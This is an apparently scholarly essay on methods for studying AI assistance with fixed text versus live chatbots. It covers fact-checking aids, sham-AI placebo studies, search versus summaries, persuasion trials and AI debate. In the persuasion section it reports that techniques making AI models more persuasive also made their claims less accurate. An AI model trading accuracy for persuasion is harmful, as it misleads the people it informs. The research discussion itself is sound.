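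In the income study by Behzad and colleagues, participants scored 79.0% when they saw only the model's prediction and 82.5% when they also saw its confidence. Participants who saw the confidence score were more likely to follow the model when it was wrong with high confidence, and less likely when it was wrong with low confidence. The confidence score would probably have looked less useful if the researchers had made all eight errors overconfident, and more useful if they had made none of them overconfident. The group without AI scored 78.0%, but the researchers recruited it in a separate batch, so the comparison between the two AI groups is more trustworthy.

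### One fact-checker in nine forms

Jain and colleagues came closest to testing the parts of a package separately. Their evaluation set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and trained raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on demonstrations by skilled human fact-checkers.

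The AI's accuracy was 87.7% when it did the whole task without a participant (its model-alone score), while individual people working unaided scored 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the AI's outputs agreed, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%, so participants had to get help with these sentences from an assistant that was less accurate than they were.

In a second round, the researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided and nine saw different parts of the output, including one that saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The unaided group scored 67.3% this time, which is the right baseline because that group took part alongside the others. Only the group that saw search results with selected quotations clearly beat it, scoring 73.3%. The group that saw search results alone scored 68.7%, and the group that saw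 opposing outputs scored 64.9%.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not report the 45%, which follows from the other two figures in its row. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised people's scores by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered them by about 19 when it was wrong. Evidence alone did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong, perhaps because the AI's quotations were often still sound.

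The result for evidence is less secure than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, and with nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five. In a third round, with several hundred people per group from the same, now more experienced pool, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Unaided participants scored 74.1% on these sentences, and the full output, including confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Part of the change may come from which people returned rather than from practice, but it fits the formula above, because people who do better alone have less to gain from advice and more to lose.

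### Two suggestions for hard questions

Xu and colleagues tried to extend this work to a wider range of tasks. They assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deceptive behaviour, and selected those where GPT-5-mini was least confident. On the 122 hard questions they used for testing, people without help scored 28.4%, the model alone scored 37.7%, and people who saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations scored 38.3%.

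On the 46 questions the model got right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the total gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. When the researchers combined people's answers to each question by majority vote, the gain shrank to about 3 points, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

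The study counted the model as right or wrong by its majority answer across 20 separate outputs, not by the text participants read. When that majority answer was wrong, participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and 22% of those adopted answers were correct, so some of the packages must have contained the right answer. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Swapping the order might therefore have changed the result, even with the same wording.

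The comparison with unaided people has weaknesses too. Xu and colleagues recruited 46 people to answer with the suggestions, and don't report randomly assigning people to this group or the much larger unaided one. The unaided group answered questions from the whole set, while the assisted group saw only hard ones. Unaided participants could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so the 10-point difference compares prepared suggestions with whatever help people found for themselves.

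Jain and colleagues found the largest benefit from evidence without a verdict, while most of the gain in the study by Xu and colleagues came from people adopting answers that were already correct. Both teams could describe their treatment as "the information the AI provides", although the contents were quite different. Search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts, confidence scores and alternative answers can each help or mislead people in different circumstances. A claim about the effect of AI information means little unless it specifies which of these the information included, how often they were wrong and on which cases.

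### Freezing the text

The last step is to freeze the package, which protects the study from model updates. Freezing also allowed Jain and colleagues to study how practice affected people's results. They gave people the same fact-checks in later rounds, so the change in results could not have come from a change in the assistance, as it could have with a live system.

The drawback is that the result is specific to one model at one time. The sentences in the fact-checking study came from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024, and stronger models have appeared since. The choice of cases also depends on the old model, because both studies picked items where a particular AI was uncertain. A newer AI would be confident about many of them and uncertain about others. To update either study, the researchers would therefore have to select the hard cases again as well as replace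 the saved text.

If a study reports people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, readers can partly adjust its results for a better model. Suppose a newer fact-checker were right about 90% of the 280 sentences. If people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the second round, they would score about 78% with evidence alone and about 82% with reasoning and verdicts added, which would reverse the ranking. Jain and colleagues saw signs of this in their own data: some fuller forms of help outperformed evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

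The adjustment assumes that a newer model's mistakes are as easy to spot as the old one's, but they may be harder. Repeating the study with new output would be more reliable. Xu and colleagues published their prompts, so others can more easily build an equivalent package from a later model. It would also help to freeze packages from two or more models at the start and randomly assign participants to them, so that researchers can see how much of the effect depends on the model.

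## Screen, attention and expectation

Even when a package's wording is fixed, how much people gain from it can depend on how the screen presents it, how closely they read it and whether they believe that an AI is helping. If researchers ignore these influences, they may attribute their effects to the information itself.

### The same facts as a summary or as links

A chatbot usually gives people a finished summary, while a search engine gives them links to open and compare. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants in all, on whether this difference affects how deeply people learn. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting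 a vegetable garden, researched the subject with either ChatGPT or Google, and then wrote the advice.

That experiment can't show that the form of the answer mattered, because ChatGPT and Google may have given people different facts. Earlier work had the same problem. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) compared 91 students who used either ChatGPT or Google, and found that the ChatGPT users made less mental effort and inquired less deeply. In *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, medical students who used ChatGPT or Google gave more detailed answers than those who got a paper or a video, but these groups also had different material to draw on.

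In Melumad and Yun's second experiment, 1,979 participants each typed one query, but all received the same facts whatever they typed, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the terms used here, both were fixed-information arms. The third experiment held the platform constant. People researched a healthier lifestyle with either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview, the summary that Google generates for a search, so a preference for one company's product could not explain the difference.

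People who learned from summaries consistently reported learning fewer new things and feeling less ownership of their advice. They also spent less time learning and writing, and their advice was shorter and more alike from one person to the next. In the fourth experiment, other people rated the advice from the third. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports 1,501 evaluators. The evaluators did not know where the advice came from, but they found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it.

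These blind ratings are the most convincing outcome measure because they don't depend on how much people think they learned. But the raters judged advice from the Google experiment, in which the facts could differ between groups. The experiment with the best control, in which the facts were identical, relied on participants' own reports and on measurements of their behaviour and writing.

People offered the same facts may also read different ones. With a list of links, one person might open only the second and fourth, while another opens only the others. Their advice would then differ more than that of two people who had read the same summary, even if links and summaries taught equally well. This could explain some of the difference in originality, but not why link readers also reported learning more.

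The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, which probably depends on the task. Participants in Si and colleagues' study judged claims about equally well with a ChatGPT paragraph and with Wikipedia passages. Judging whether Neptune has more than 13 moons requires one fact, which a summary can supply. Advising a friend on a vegetable garden requires selecting and combining many facts, and a summary does some of that for people. The participants giving advice also weren't paid according to its quality, as Hedrih points out, so they had little reason to go beyond the summary.

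Researchers who want to imitate a chatbot should give participants something that looks like a chatbot's answer. If they replace its summary with a list of sources, participants may work harder on the material than they would with the chatbot. Participants may work less hard than they would with the real system if it shows sources and the prepared information condenses them.

### Reading what is on the screen

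Putting a text in front of people also makes them more likely to read it. The point goes back to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which examined how researchers evaluate an AI's explanations. Researchers often asked people to predict what the AI would decide, which is a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real one. People have to study the AI's output to make that prediction, but they can ignore it when making a real decision. Buçinca and colleagues argued that people avoid mental effort when they can, even in serious matters such as medical diagnosis, so results from proxy tasks may not hold for real decisions.

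They tested this with 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time about whether a meal's fat content exceeded some percentage. Its explanations either showed four photographs of similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation and 65 also saw explanations of both kinds.

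| People who saw both kinds of explanation | Proxy task | Actual task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that showed similar meals more | 58% | 35% |

A designer who ran only the proxy task would have chosen the similar meals, but people doing the real task preferred the ingredient lists. Their preference was also a poor guide to how well they performed. When the AI was wrong, they answered 63% of questions correctly with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists, which they trusted more.

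Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably real. Their explanation for it is less certain, because they did not measure attention and the two tasks also differed in other ways, including the question, the pay and whether people saw the right answer. The closest evidence for it comes from 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud while doing the actual task. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people attend to them. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but the possibility is a reason not to add a think-aloud exercise to a study meant to measure ordinary reading.

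Even in their actual task, the AI's recommendation appeared without anyone asking for it, so both tasks used information packages. The tasks differed in whether people could finish without reading the package. A study is closer to the proxy task if participants must summarise the AI's text or answer questions about it before they continue, and closer to everyday use if the text appears beside a question they can answer on their own.

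Suppose that reading a package raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. Average accuracy would rise by 19 points in a study where 95% of people read it, but by only 10 points at work if half of them read the same text. The harm from a wrong package scales in the same way. This calculation assumes that readers and non-readers would benefit equally from reading it, which may not be true, and it doesn't account for whether people would consult the assistant at all.

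The design of a package study sets how much attention participants pay to the information. This does not always overstate the attention they would pay to a live system's answers, since people may read an answer more carefully when they have asked for it.

*Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* describes a later experiment by Melumad and Yun in which participants used a version of ChatGPT that supplied live web links with its summaries. Once participants had the summary, they were not motivated to open the sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary search. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, put their quoted evidence directly on the screen. If a chatbot puts the same evidence behind a link, many users will never see it.

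People may pay different amounts of attention to the same text on a screen. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment by Morita and colleagues that added AI-generated images or summaries to digital stories. The additions improved scores on a test after reading, but eye tracking showed that readers differed widely in how much they used them. Summaries drew more consistent attention than images alone. Researchers can use eye tracking to check whether someone looked at a paragraph, though not whether they understood it. This would help them distinguish people who ignored the prepared information from those who saw it but weren't convinced.

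### Believing that an AI is helping

An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by the belief that one is being helped, regardless of the actual help given. Drug trials control for it by giving some patients a placebo. The equivalent for AI is a sham system that does nothing.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI was watching them through their webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. No AI was involved. The belief raised people's expectations of their own performance but did not significantly change their error rate in either experiment. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may only be because people who are good at the puzzles expect to do well.

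*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Aalto University in Finland, did report an effect on performance. Its 64 participants each completed 400 trials with electrodes on their fingers. In each trial, they saw a letter for a twentieth of a second before scribbled lines covered it, then chose which of two letters it had been. For half of the trials, the screen said that an AI was active and adapting the pace to their stress and performance, but the pace was random throughout.

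In estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at about 142 of 200 letters with the AI and 130 without it. The measured gain was far smaller. Among the 58 people whose performance data the researchers kept, accuracy was 90.07% with the sham AI and 89.35% without it, a difference of about one and a half letters in 200. Responses took an average of 604 milliseconds with the sham AI and 611 without it. Practice had a larger effect on speed, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

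Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to choose. In that model, people gathered evidence faster when they thought the AI was on, and waited for slightly more of it before answering. This would explain why they became both faster and more accurate, even though answering faster normally makes people less accurate.

The effect on speed is less certain than the paper suggests. Its standardised size, the average difference divided by how much that difference varies between people, was 0.12. That gives a test statistic of 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, whereas researchers usually look for about 2. Kloft and colleagues found a clear effect because they analysed around 22,500 separate responses. Their regression let people differ in average speed, but not in how much the sham AI changed it. If that change does vary between people, the regression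 will overstate the certainty of the result.

After learning of the deception, 27 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had partly believed in it and 10 said they had not believed in it at all. The effect on speed did not depend on their answer. Some participants may have overstated their earlier doubts because they now knew the truth. But if those doubts were real, something other than belief must have made the doubters faster.

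Half of the participants had read that the AI would make them perform worse and feel more stressed. They still expected to do well, and the description made no clear difference to their speed or accuracy. They may not have understood the warning, since an online follow-up suggests that it can lower expectations when people do. In the follow-up, 90 people read the negative description but did not do the task. Those who had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing expected the AI to add about 3 correct answers, compared with about 20 among those who could continue without understanding it.

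Recent evidence gives less support for an effect on performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students each used an ordinary office mouse to click on targets under three conditions. One made no claims about AI, one had supposed AI correction of the cursor, and one had a fake sensor that supposedly let an AI respond to the student's body. On a seven-point scale, expected performance was 3.6 without the AI claims and about 5.6 with either of them. Speed, errors, workload and usability did not differ significantly, although some students called the mouse "smoother" and "faster" in interviews.

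The two sets of results are compatible, although this looks like a failed replication. A combined measure of speed and accuracy was 0.5% higher with the first sham AI than without it, and 1.1% higher with the second. In the Aalto experiment, people responded 1.1% faster. Detecting a standardised effect of 0.12 with 80% probability would take about 550 people who each tried both conditions, and the mouse study had 28. Neither study can distinguish a very small effect from none, but together they make a large effect unlikely, at least for tasks like these.

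Spotting letters and clicking on targets involve no advice, however. In a study of prepared information, a label can also affect whether people accept what they read, though the evidence is mixed. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* cites work by Reis and colleagues in which people judged advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it when told that AI was involved. It also cites work by Huschens and colleagues that found similar or higher trust in AI text. According to von Felten and colleagues, Leffrang and Mueller found that calling a statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they took its advice. An AI label could therefore make a package look more or less useful than the same text without the label.

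### What the control arm should read

Suppose participants in the fixed-information arm read 300 words headed "AI assistant" while those in the control arm read nothing. The first group gets useful facts, but it also spends more time on the question and has a reason to feel helped, and any of these could raise its score. If the control group reads a text of the same length, with an equally confident tone and equally respectable sources, the groups no longer differ in how much they read.

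*ReLay* (2026) compared human-written summaries that people could only read with AI-generated summaries that they could also discuss. The human summaries averaged 398 words and the AI ones 285. Because length and authorship differed along with interaction, a difference in understanding can't be attributed to any one of the three.

The right control text depends on which effect the researchers want to measure. Text with the same facts but no AI label lets them measure the effect of the label, while text with the label but without the useful facts lets them measure the effect of the facts. A two-by-two design measures both by randomly assigning people among the four combinations of content and label.

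For the Neptune claim, one text could give the spacecraft and the number of moons, and another of the same length could describe the planet's discovery and weather. Some readers would see each text with an AI label, and others would see it with no stated source. The scores below are invented.

| | No AI label | AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background text | 42% | 46% | 4 points |
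| Useful facts | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Effect of the facts | 18 points | 24 points | |

People can't answer the question from the background text, so the 4-point gain in the first row is an expectancy effect. Perhaps people tried harder because they felt supported. With useful facts, the label adds 10 points. The extra 6 points are the interaction between content and label, and probably arose because people followed the facts more readily when they thought an AI had supplied them.

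A simpler study that compared only labelled facts with unlabelled background would find a difference of 28 points. The full design splits this into 18 points for the facts alone, 4 for the label alone and 6 for the combination. If the package were wrong, accepting it more readily would lower accuracy. Researchers should therefore calculate these figures separately for right and wrong advice, because otherwise a label that makes people follow all advice could appear to have no effect.

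A four-arm trial needs many participants if its main purpose is to measure the interaction. The interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of the average effect of the facts. In the example, the average effects are 21 points for the facts and 7 for the label, and the interaction is 6 points. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the effect of the facts would take (2 × 21 ÷ 6)² = 49 times as many people. Most studies will be able to estimate only the two average effects.

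Readers in the cells without a label may guess that the paragraph came from a chatbot. If they do, the label effect will look too small. Kloft and colleagues suggest comparing a sham AI with a sham human operator. This stops the guessing, but people also have expectations about human help, so the study compares AI help with human help, not with help from an unstated source.

Prepared information has an advantage over a live system because researchers can more easily hide its source. Someone typing to a chatbot generally knows what it is, but researchers can remove the label from a saved paragraph without changing a word. Kosch and colleagues note that participants in interface studies can often tell the new system from the old one, so researchers can't hide the treatment as they would in a drug trial. In their literature search, they found only four studies that compared a working system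 with a sham.

### Whether expectation belongs in the result

One objection is that these controls remove a real effect of AI assistance. People who use an AI assistant know they are using one. If knowing this makes them more confident or more willing to accept an answer, the assistant affects their performance partly through that knowledge. Kloft and colleagues themselves suggest that part of the gain from working with an AI may come from people performing better because they expect to.

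The objection is right for some questions. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an assistant wants to know how they will perform when they know what they are using, so it should compare the assistant, under its real name, with current practice. A study without the label would estimate performance in a situation that will never arise in the hospital.

Other questions call for removing the label or holding it constant. A developer may want to know whether better information would help users more. A researcher may want to know whether a package's facts explain its effect, or whether the same facts in a textbook would work as well. In both cases an expectancy effect is a source of error, because it could raise scores even if the package contained nothing useful.

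Even for the hospital's question, participants' expectations have to resemble those of staff in practice. Participants who read that they are testing a "cutting-edge" and "reliable" system, as half of the Aalto participants did, may expect more of it than staff expect of software they use every day. Expectations also change with use. On a scale where 50 meant no difference and 100 meant faster with the AI, the Aalto participants gave an average of 62 before the letter task and 55 after it, although the task took only about 17 minutes. An effect that depends on high expectations may therefore not last beyond the first week of use.

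### Deception and debriefing

Sham systems work only if participants believe in them, so researchers take care to make them convincing. Von Felten and colleagues staged a small error while setting up the AI mouse and asked participants to take off their watches, supposedly to avoid disturbing a sensor that in fact measured nothing. They told participants the truth at the end (debriefing), as did Kloft and colleagues, who then asked for consent again because participants had first agreed to a study that was not what they thought.

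Whether participants say they believed the deception depends partly on when researchers ask. Von Felten and colleagues asked about deception before revealing it, and none of their 28 participants had suspected any. In the Aalto study, researchers asked after the reveal, and 37 of 64 participants expressed at least some doubt. The two studies also had different participants and tasks, so the order may not explain the whole difference, but asking before the reveal keeps hindsight from influencing the answers.

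A two-by-two study of prepared text can involve less deception. If an AI writes both the useful and the background text, the AI label is true wherever it appears. Participants who see no label aren't told the source, so the study still withholds information. If some participants read wrong answers, the debriefing should also give them the correct ones.

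## What conversation adds to the same information

Researchers can put a saved text in a chat window and label it as an AI's answer, but readers still can't reply to it. Someone checking the Neptune claim with a live chatbot can raise doubts, ask for a simpler explanation, go through the facts one at a time, or repeat the answer in their own words so that the chatbot can correct a misunderstanding. If the claim is ambiguous, the chatbot can also ask whether a flyby counts as a visit.

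Most of these exchanges also change what the person reads. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) gives an example from a study of blind and low-vision people learning about unfamiliar kinds of chart. One participant had a prepared explanation of the violin plot, which shows how a set of values is spread out, and asked a chatbot for a better one. The chatbot described the plot as a mix of a boxplot and a smoothed histogram, an analogy that was not in the researchers' text. If the analogy helped, a researcher could have added it to the text for the next reader.

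The question of whether conversation helps has two versions. A clinic choosing between a leaflet and a chatbot wants to know which works better overall, including any extra facts the chatbot supplies. A researcher studying the effect of the conversation itself wants to know whether the chatbot would still do better if the text had the same facts, the same number of words and took the same amount of the reader's time. Most published comparisons address the clinic's question. They can help with the researcher's question only if one checks what else the conversation group received.

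### Changing people's opinions

In the largest comparison, conversation with an AI model changed people's opinions more than a written message did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 participants. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with an AI model that tried to change their view, and rated the statement again. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than its message did, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

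The people who had a conversation also spent far more time on the issue. Their conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, while most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. They probably read more facts as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the whole GPT-4o difference and twelve for the GPT-4.5 difference.

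I don't expect extra claims to explain all of conversation's advantage, though. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its prompt told it to use information, but fewer than ten with other prompts, and a 200-word message also contains some claims. The rate is also based only on a correlation across strategies that differ in other ways. The experiments don't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from the additional minutes and how much from the chance to reply.

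Giving a chatbot more information about someone beforehand seems to add little to how well it persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some cases their demographic details, and also trained models on such data. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. The test doesn't remove all tailoring, because a model in an ordinary conversation can still respond to whatever people type.

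Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to isolating the effect of the back-and-forth. They asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons and rate how sure they were that it was true. In an experiment with 903 believers, 336 then discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, 364 read a single message that GPT-5.2 had written in response to their reasons, and 203 talked with the AI about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after the discussion, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the discussion's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%.

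The AI wrote this message separately for each person after reading that person's reasons, so it was more tailored than an ordinary information package. The comparison therefore keeps much of the tailoring but removes the later turns of the conversation. Those turns may have helped by answering objections, or just by adding more evidence.

Costello and colleagues' other experiment, with 1,290 participants, offers some evidence on whether the amount of information matters. Telling the AI to be brief cut its output per conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and its factual claims from about 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the brief version and 10.9 with the standard one, so shortening the conversation did not detectably weaken the effect. At Hackenburg's rate of 0.30 points per claim, the brief version should have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less than the standard one, but the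 95% interval for the difference extends only to 1.5 points less. The rate may not apply to conspiracy theories, or additional claims may stop helping after a certain point in a conversation. Evidence still mattered a great deal, since belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

People who find a conversation tiresome can also quit, which makes the remaining participants look more persuadable. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 5.1% of people in the discussion group dropped out after starting, compared with 0.8% of those who got the message. Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. Under that assumption, the discussion had an effect of 12.5 points relative to the unrelated chat and the message had an effect of 10.3. The message therefore produced 82% of the discussion's effect,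 slightly more than without the assumption.

### Opinion studies without a clear winner

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) found that people changed their answers about as often after reading as after chatting. In their main experiment, conducted in Hebrew, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either chatted with a partner on Telegram or read one paragraph per question from a partner, and answered the questions again. The partner was a human for half the participants and a GPT-4-based bot for the rest. The 50 people who chatted with the bot changed 48 of their 250 answers (19.2%), and the 50 who read its paragraphs changed 46 (18.4%).

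Havin and Kleinman treat their Bayesian tests as strong evidence that the format makes no difference, which I think is too confident. Even counting all 250 answers in each group as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +8 points. A 41% advantage like the one for GPT-4o would be 7.5 points here, just inside that interval.

The measure is also coarse, because someone can move a long way towards the bot's view without switching from no to yes. Some people switched even though they had agreed with the bot at the start, so not every change was persuasion. No group answered the questions twice with nothing in between, which would have shown how many answers change anyway.

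*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of equal time. The trial randomised 1,297 parents whose children were unvaccinated, or possibly unvaccinated, against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers. One group read 589 to 680 words of official health material from their own country. Two groups talked with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and kept each message to three sentences or fewer for the other. A control group got neither the reading nor the chatbot. Readers and chatbot users both had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

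The official text raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief chatbot by 0.33. The usual chatbot wrote about 820 words, and parents spent 69 seconds longer with it than with the text, so a lack of words or time cannot explain why it did no better. The brief chatbot wrote about 370 words, and its smaller effect is consistent with people needing a certain amount of material, although its interval overlaps with the usual chatbot's. In an earlier US trial that Sehgal and colleagues discuss, a GPT-4-based chatbot beat a government brochure, but parents had spent substantially longer with the chatbot.

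The trial compared a good expert-made package with a live system, but it did not hold the information constant, because public health agencies wrote the text and GPT-4o wrote the conversations. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups gave no rating after the session, compared with 13% in the reading group, so the analysis relies on estimates for the missing ratings.

After 45 days, only the official text still had a statistically significant effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. That doesn't prove that reading has a longer-lasting effect than talking, since a significant effect and a nonsignificant one may differ very little.

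The table shows the text's effect as a percentage of the conversation's effect, calculated from the published results. It leaves out Havin and Kleinman's study because that study had no control group.

| Comparison | Fixed text | Text's effect relative to conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 words, the same kind of message for everyone | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200 words, the same kind of message for everyone | 66% |
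| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | One reply to the person's own reasons | 79% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, usual chatbot | About 600 words by health agencies | 110% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, brief chatbot | About 600 words by health agencies | 161% |

The texts that did best were longer or answered the reader's own reasons. Topics, models and countries differ between the rows, so this is only weak evidence of what makes a text an adequate substitute for conversation. But it suggests that part of conversation's advantage in the political experiments came from comparing a nine-minute conversation with a very short message.

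### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. None of the HPV materials or chatbots increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style. Across these combinations, the more people said they had learned, the more their support for a petition rose (correlation 0.87). But prompting the AI to use information did not make people more likely to act. In a second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign.

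A package of facts could therefore match a chatbot on an opinion scale and still give the wrong estimate of the chatbot's effect on behaviour. Researchers would have to measure behaviour to find out.

Opinion change also doesn't measure accuracy, because a political statement often has no correct rating. Someone whom a chatbot has moved by ten points may be better or worse informed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Testing whether conversation improves people's accuracy requires tasks with correct answers.

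### Learning the same five facts

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had each of 43 participants learn about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game in which they played a character in a story. All three versions contained the same five arguments and supporting facts, for example that recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees. In the chatbot and the game, software tracked which facts had come up and let participants finish only when they had seen all five.

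A day later, participants took a quiz on the facts. Those who had used the chatbot got 2.93 of 5 questions right on average, compared with 2.60 for the game and 2.07 for the essay. These differences were not statistically significant. The chatbot and essay groups had 14 people each, and a study of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 1.1 standard deviations, so conversation may have had a useful benefit or none.

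The groups also differed in how much exposure they had to the same facts. Chatbot sessions lasted nearly ten minutes on average and game sessions thirteen. Essay readers could leave much sooner, after a minimum that the paper gives as one minute in one place and three in another. The chatbot also asked people what they would do with the money they saved by taking the bus, which gave them a reason to think about the amount again. If the chatbot group did remember more, time and rehearsal are plausible reasons, and an essay with questions in it might have worked just as well.

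The clearest result was that 79% of chatbot users said after the session that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of essay readers and 14% of game players. Game players rated their learning at 3.30 on a five-point scale, below the essay readers' 4.07, even though they scored slightly higher on the quiz. Alavi and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't measure learning by how much people feel they learned, and this holds even if the difference in quiz scores was due to chance.

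### Tasks with right answers

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a fixed list of questions and answers. Forty-two people with work experience predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in an hour, using the weather, season and time of day. They saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, along with charts of how each factor affected its output. During practice, one group could question the chatbot about the model, and the other could consult the list. Neither group had the chatbot or the list in the final test.

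Lower scores are better in the first row of the table below and higher ones in the other two.

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Model's weak spots identified | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but their data can't support that. The 95% interval for the difference in error, calculated from the reported test, runs from about 10 bicycles in the chatbot's favour to about 15 against it. Participants as a whole beat the model by only 21 bicycles, so the chatbot could have increased that gain by nearly half or erased most of it.

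The fixed list was also a strong baseline. The researchers based it on questions people had asked in earlier tests and on topics the chatbot was meant to cover, so readers could find answers to many questions they might have asked. Participants used the help only modestly, which would shrink any difference between the chatbot and the list. Because every participant had one form of help, the study can't show whether either was better than none.

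Results from other comparisons are mixed. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts for industrial decisions. The chatbot made easier tasks feel less effortful, but this benefit disappeared as the tasks became more complex. Decisions were more accurate with the chatbot only on the first task. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a tool that let people discuss possible plans with a language model. Its users seemed to make more progress at each step, but the extra time they spent talking may have offset some of that gain.

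An interactive display can also help people without any conversation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants checking an AI's reasoning for mistakes found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text. They couldn't ask the AI anything, so the improvement came from the layout and the controls. If a plain paragraph does worse than a chatbot, the cause may therefore be its format, which a better display could fix.

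### Reading a debate or joining it

An earlier experiment controlled the amount of text more tightly than most of these studies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. Two AI debaters who had the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds, quoting passages that software checked against the original. In the static version, judges read the finished debate, while in the interactive version they could comment or question either debater after each round.

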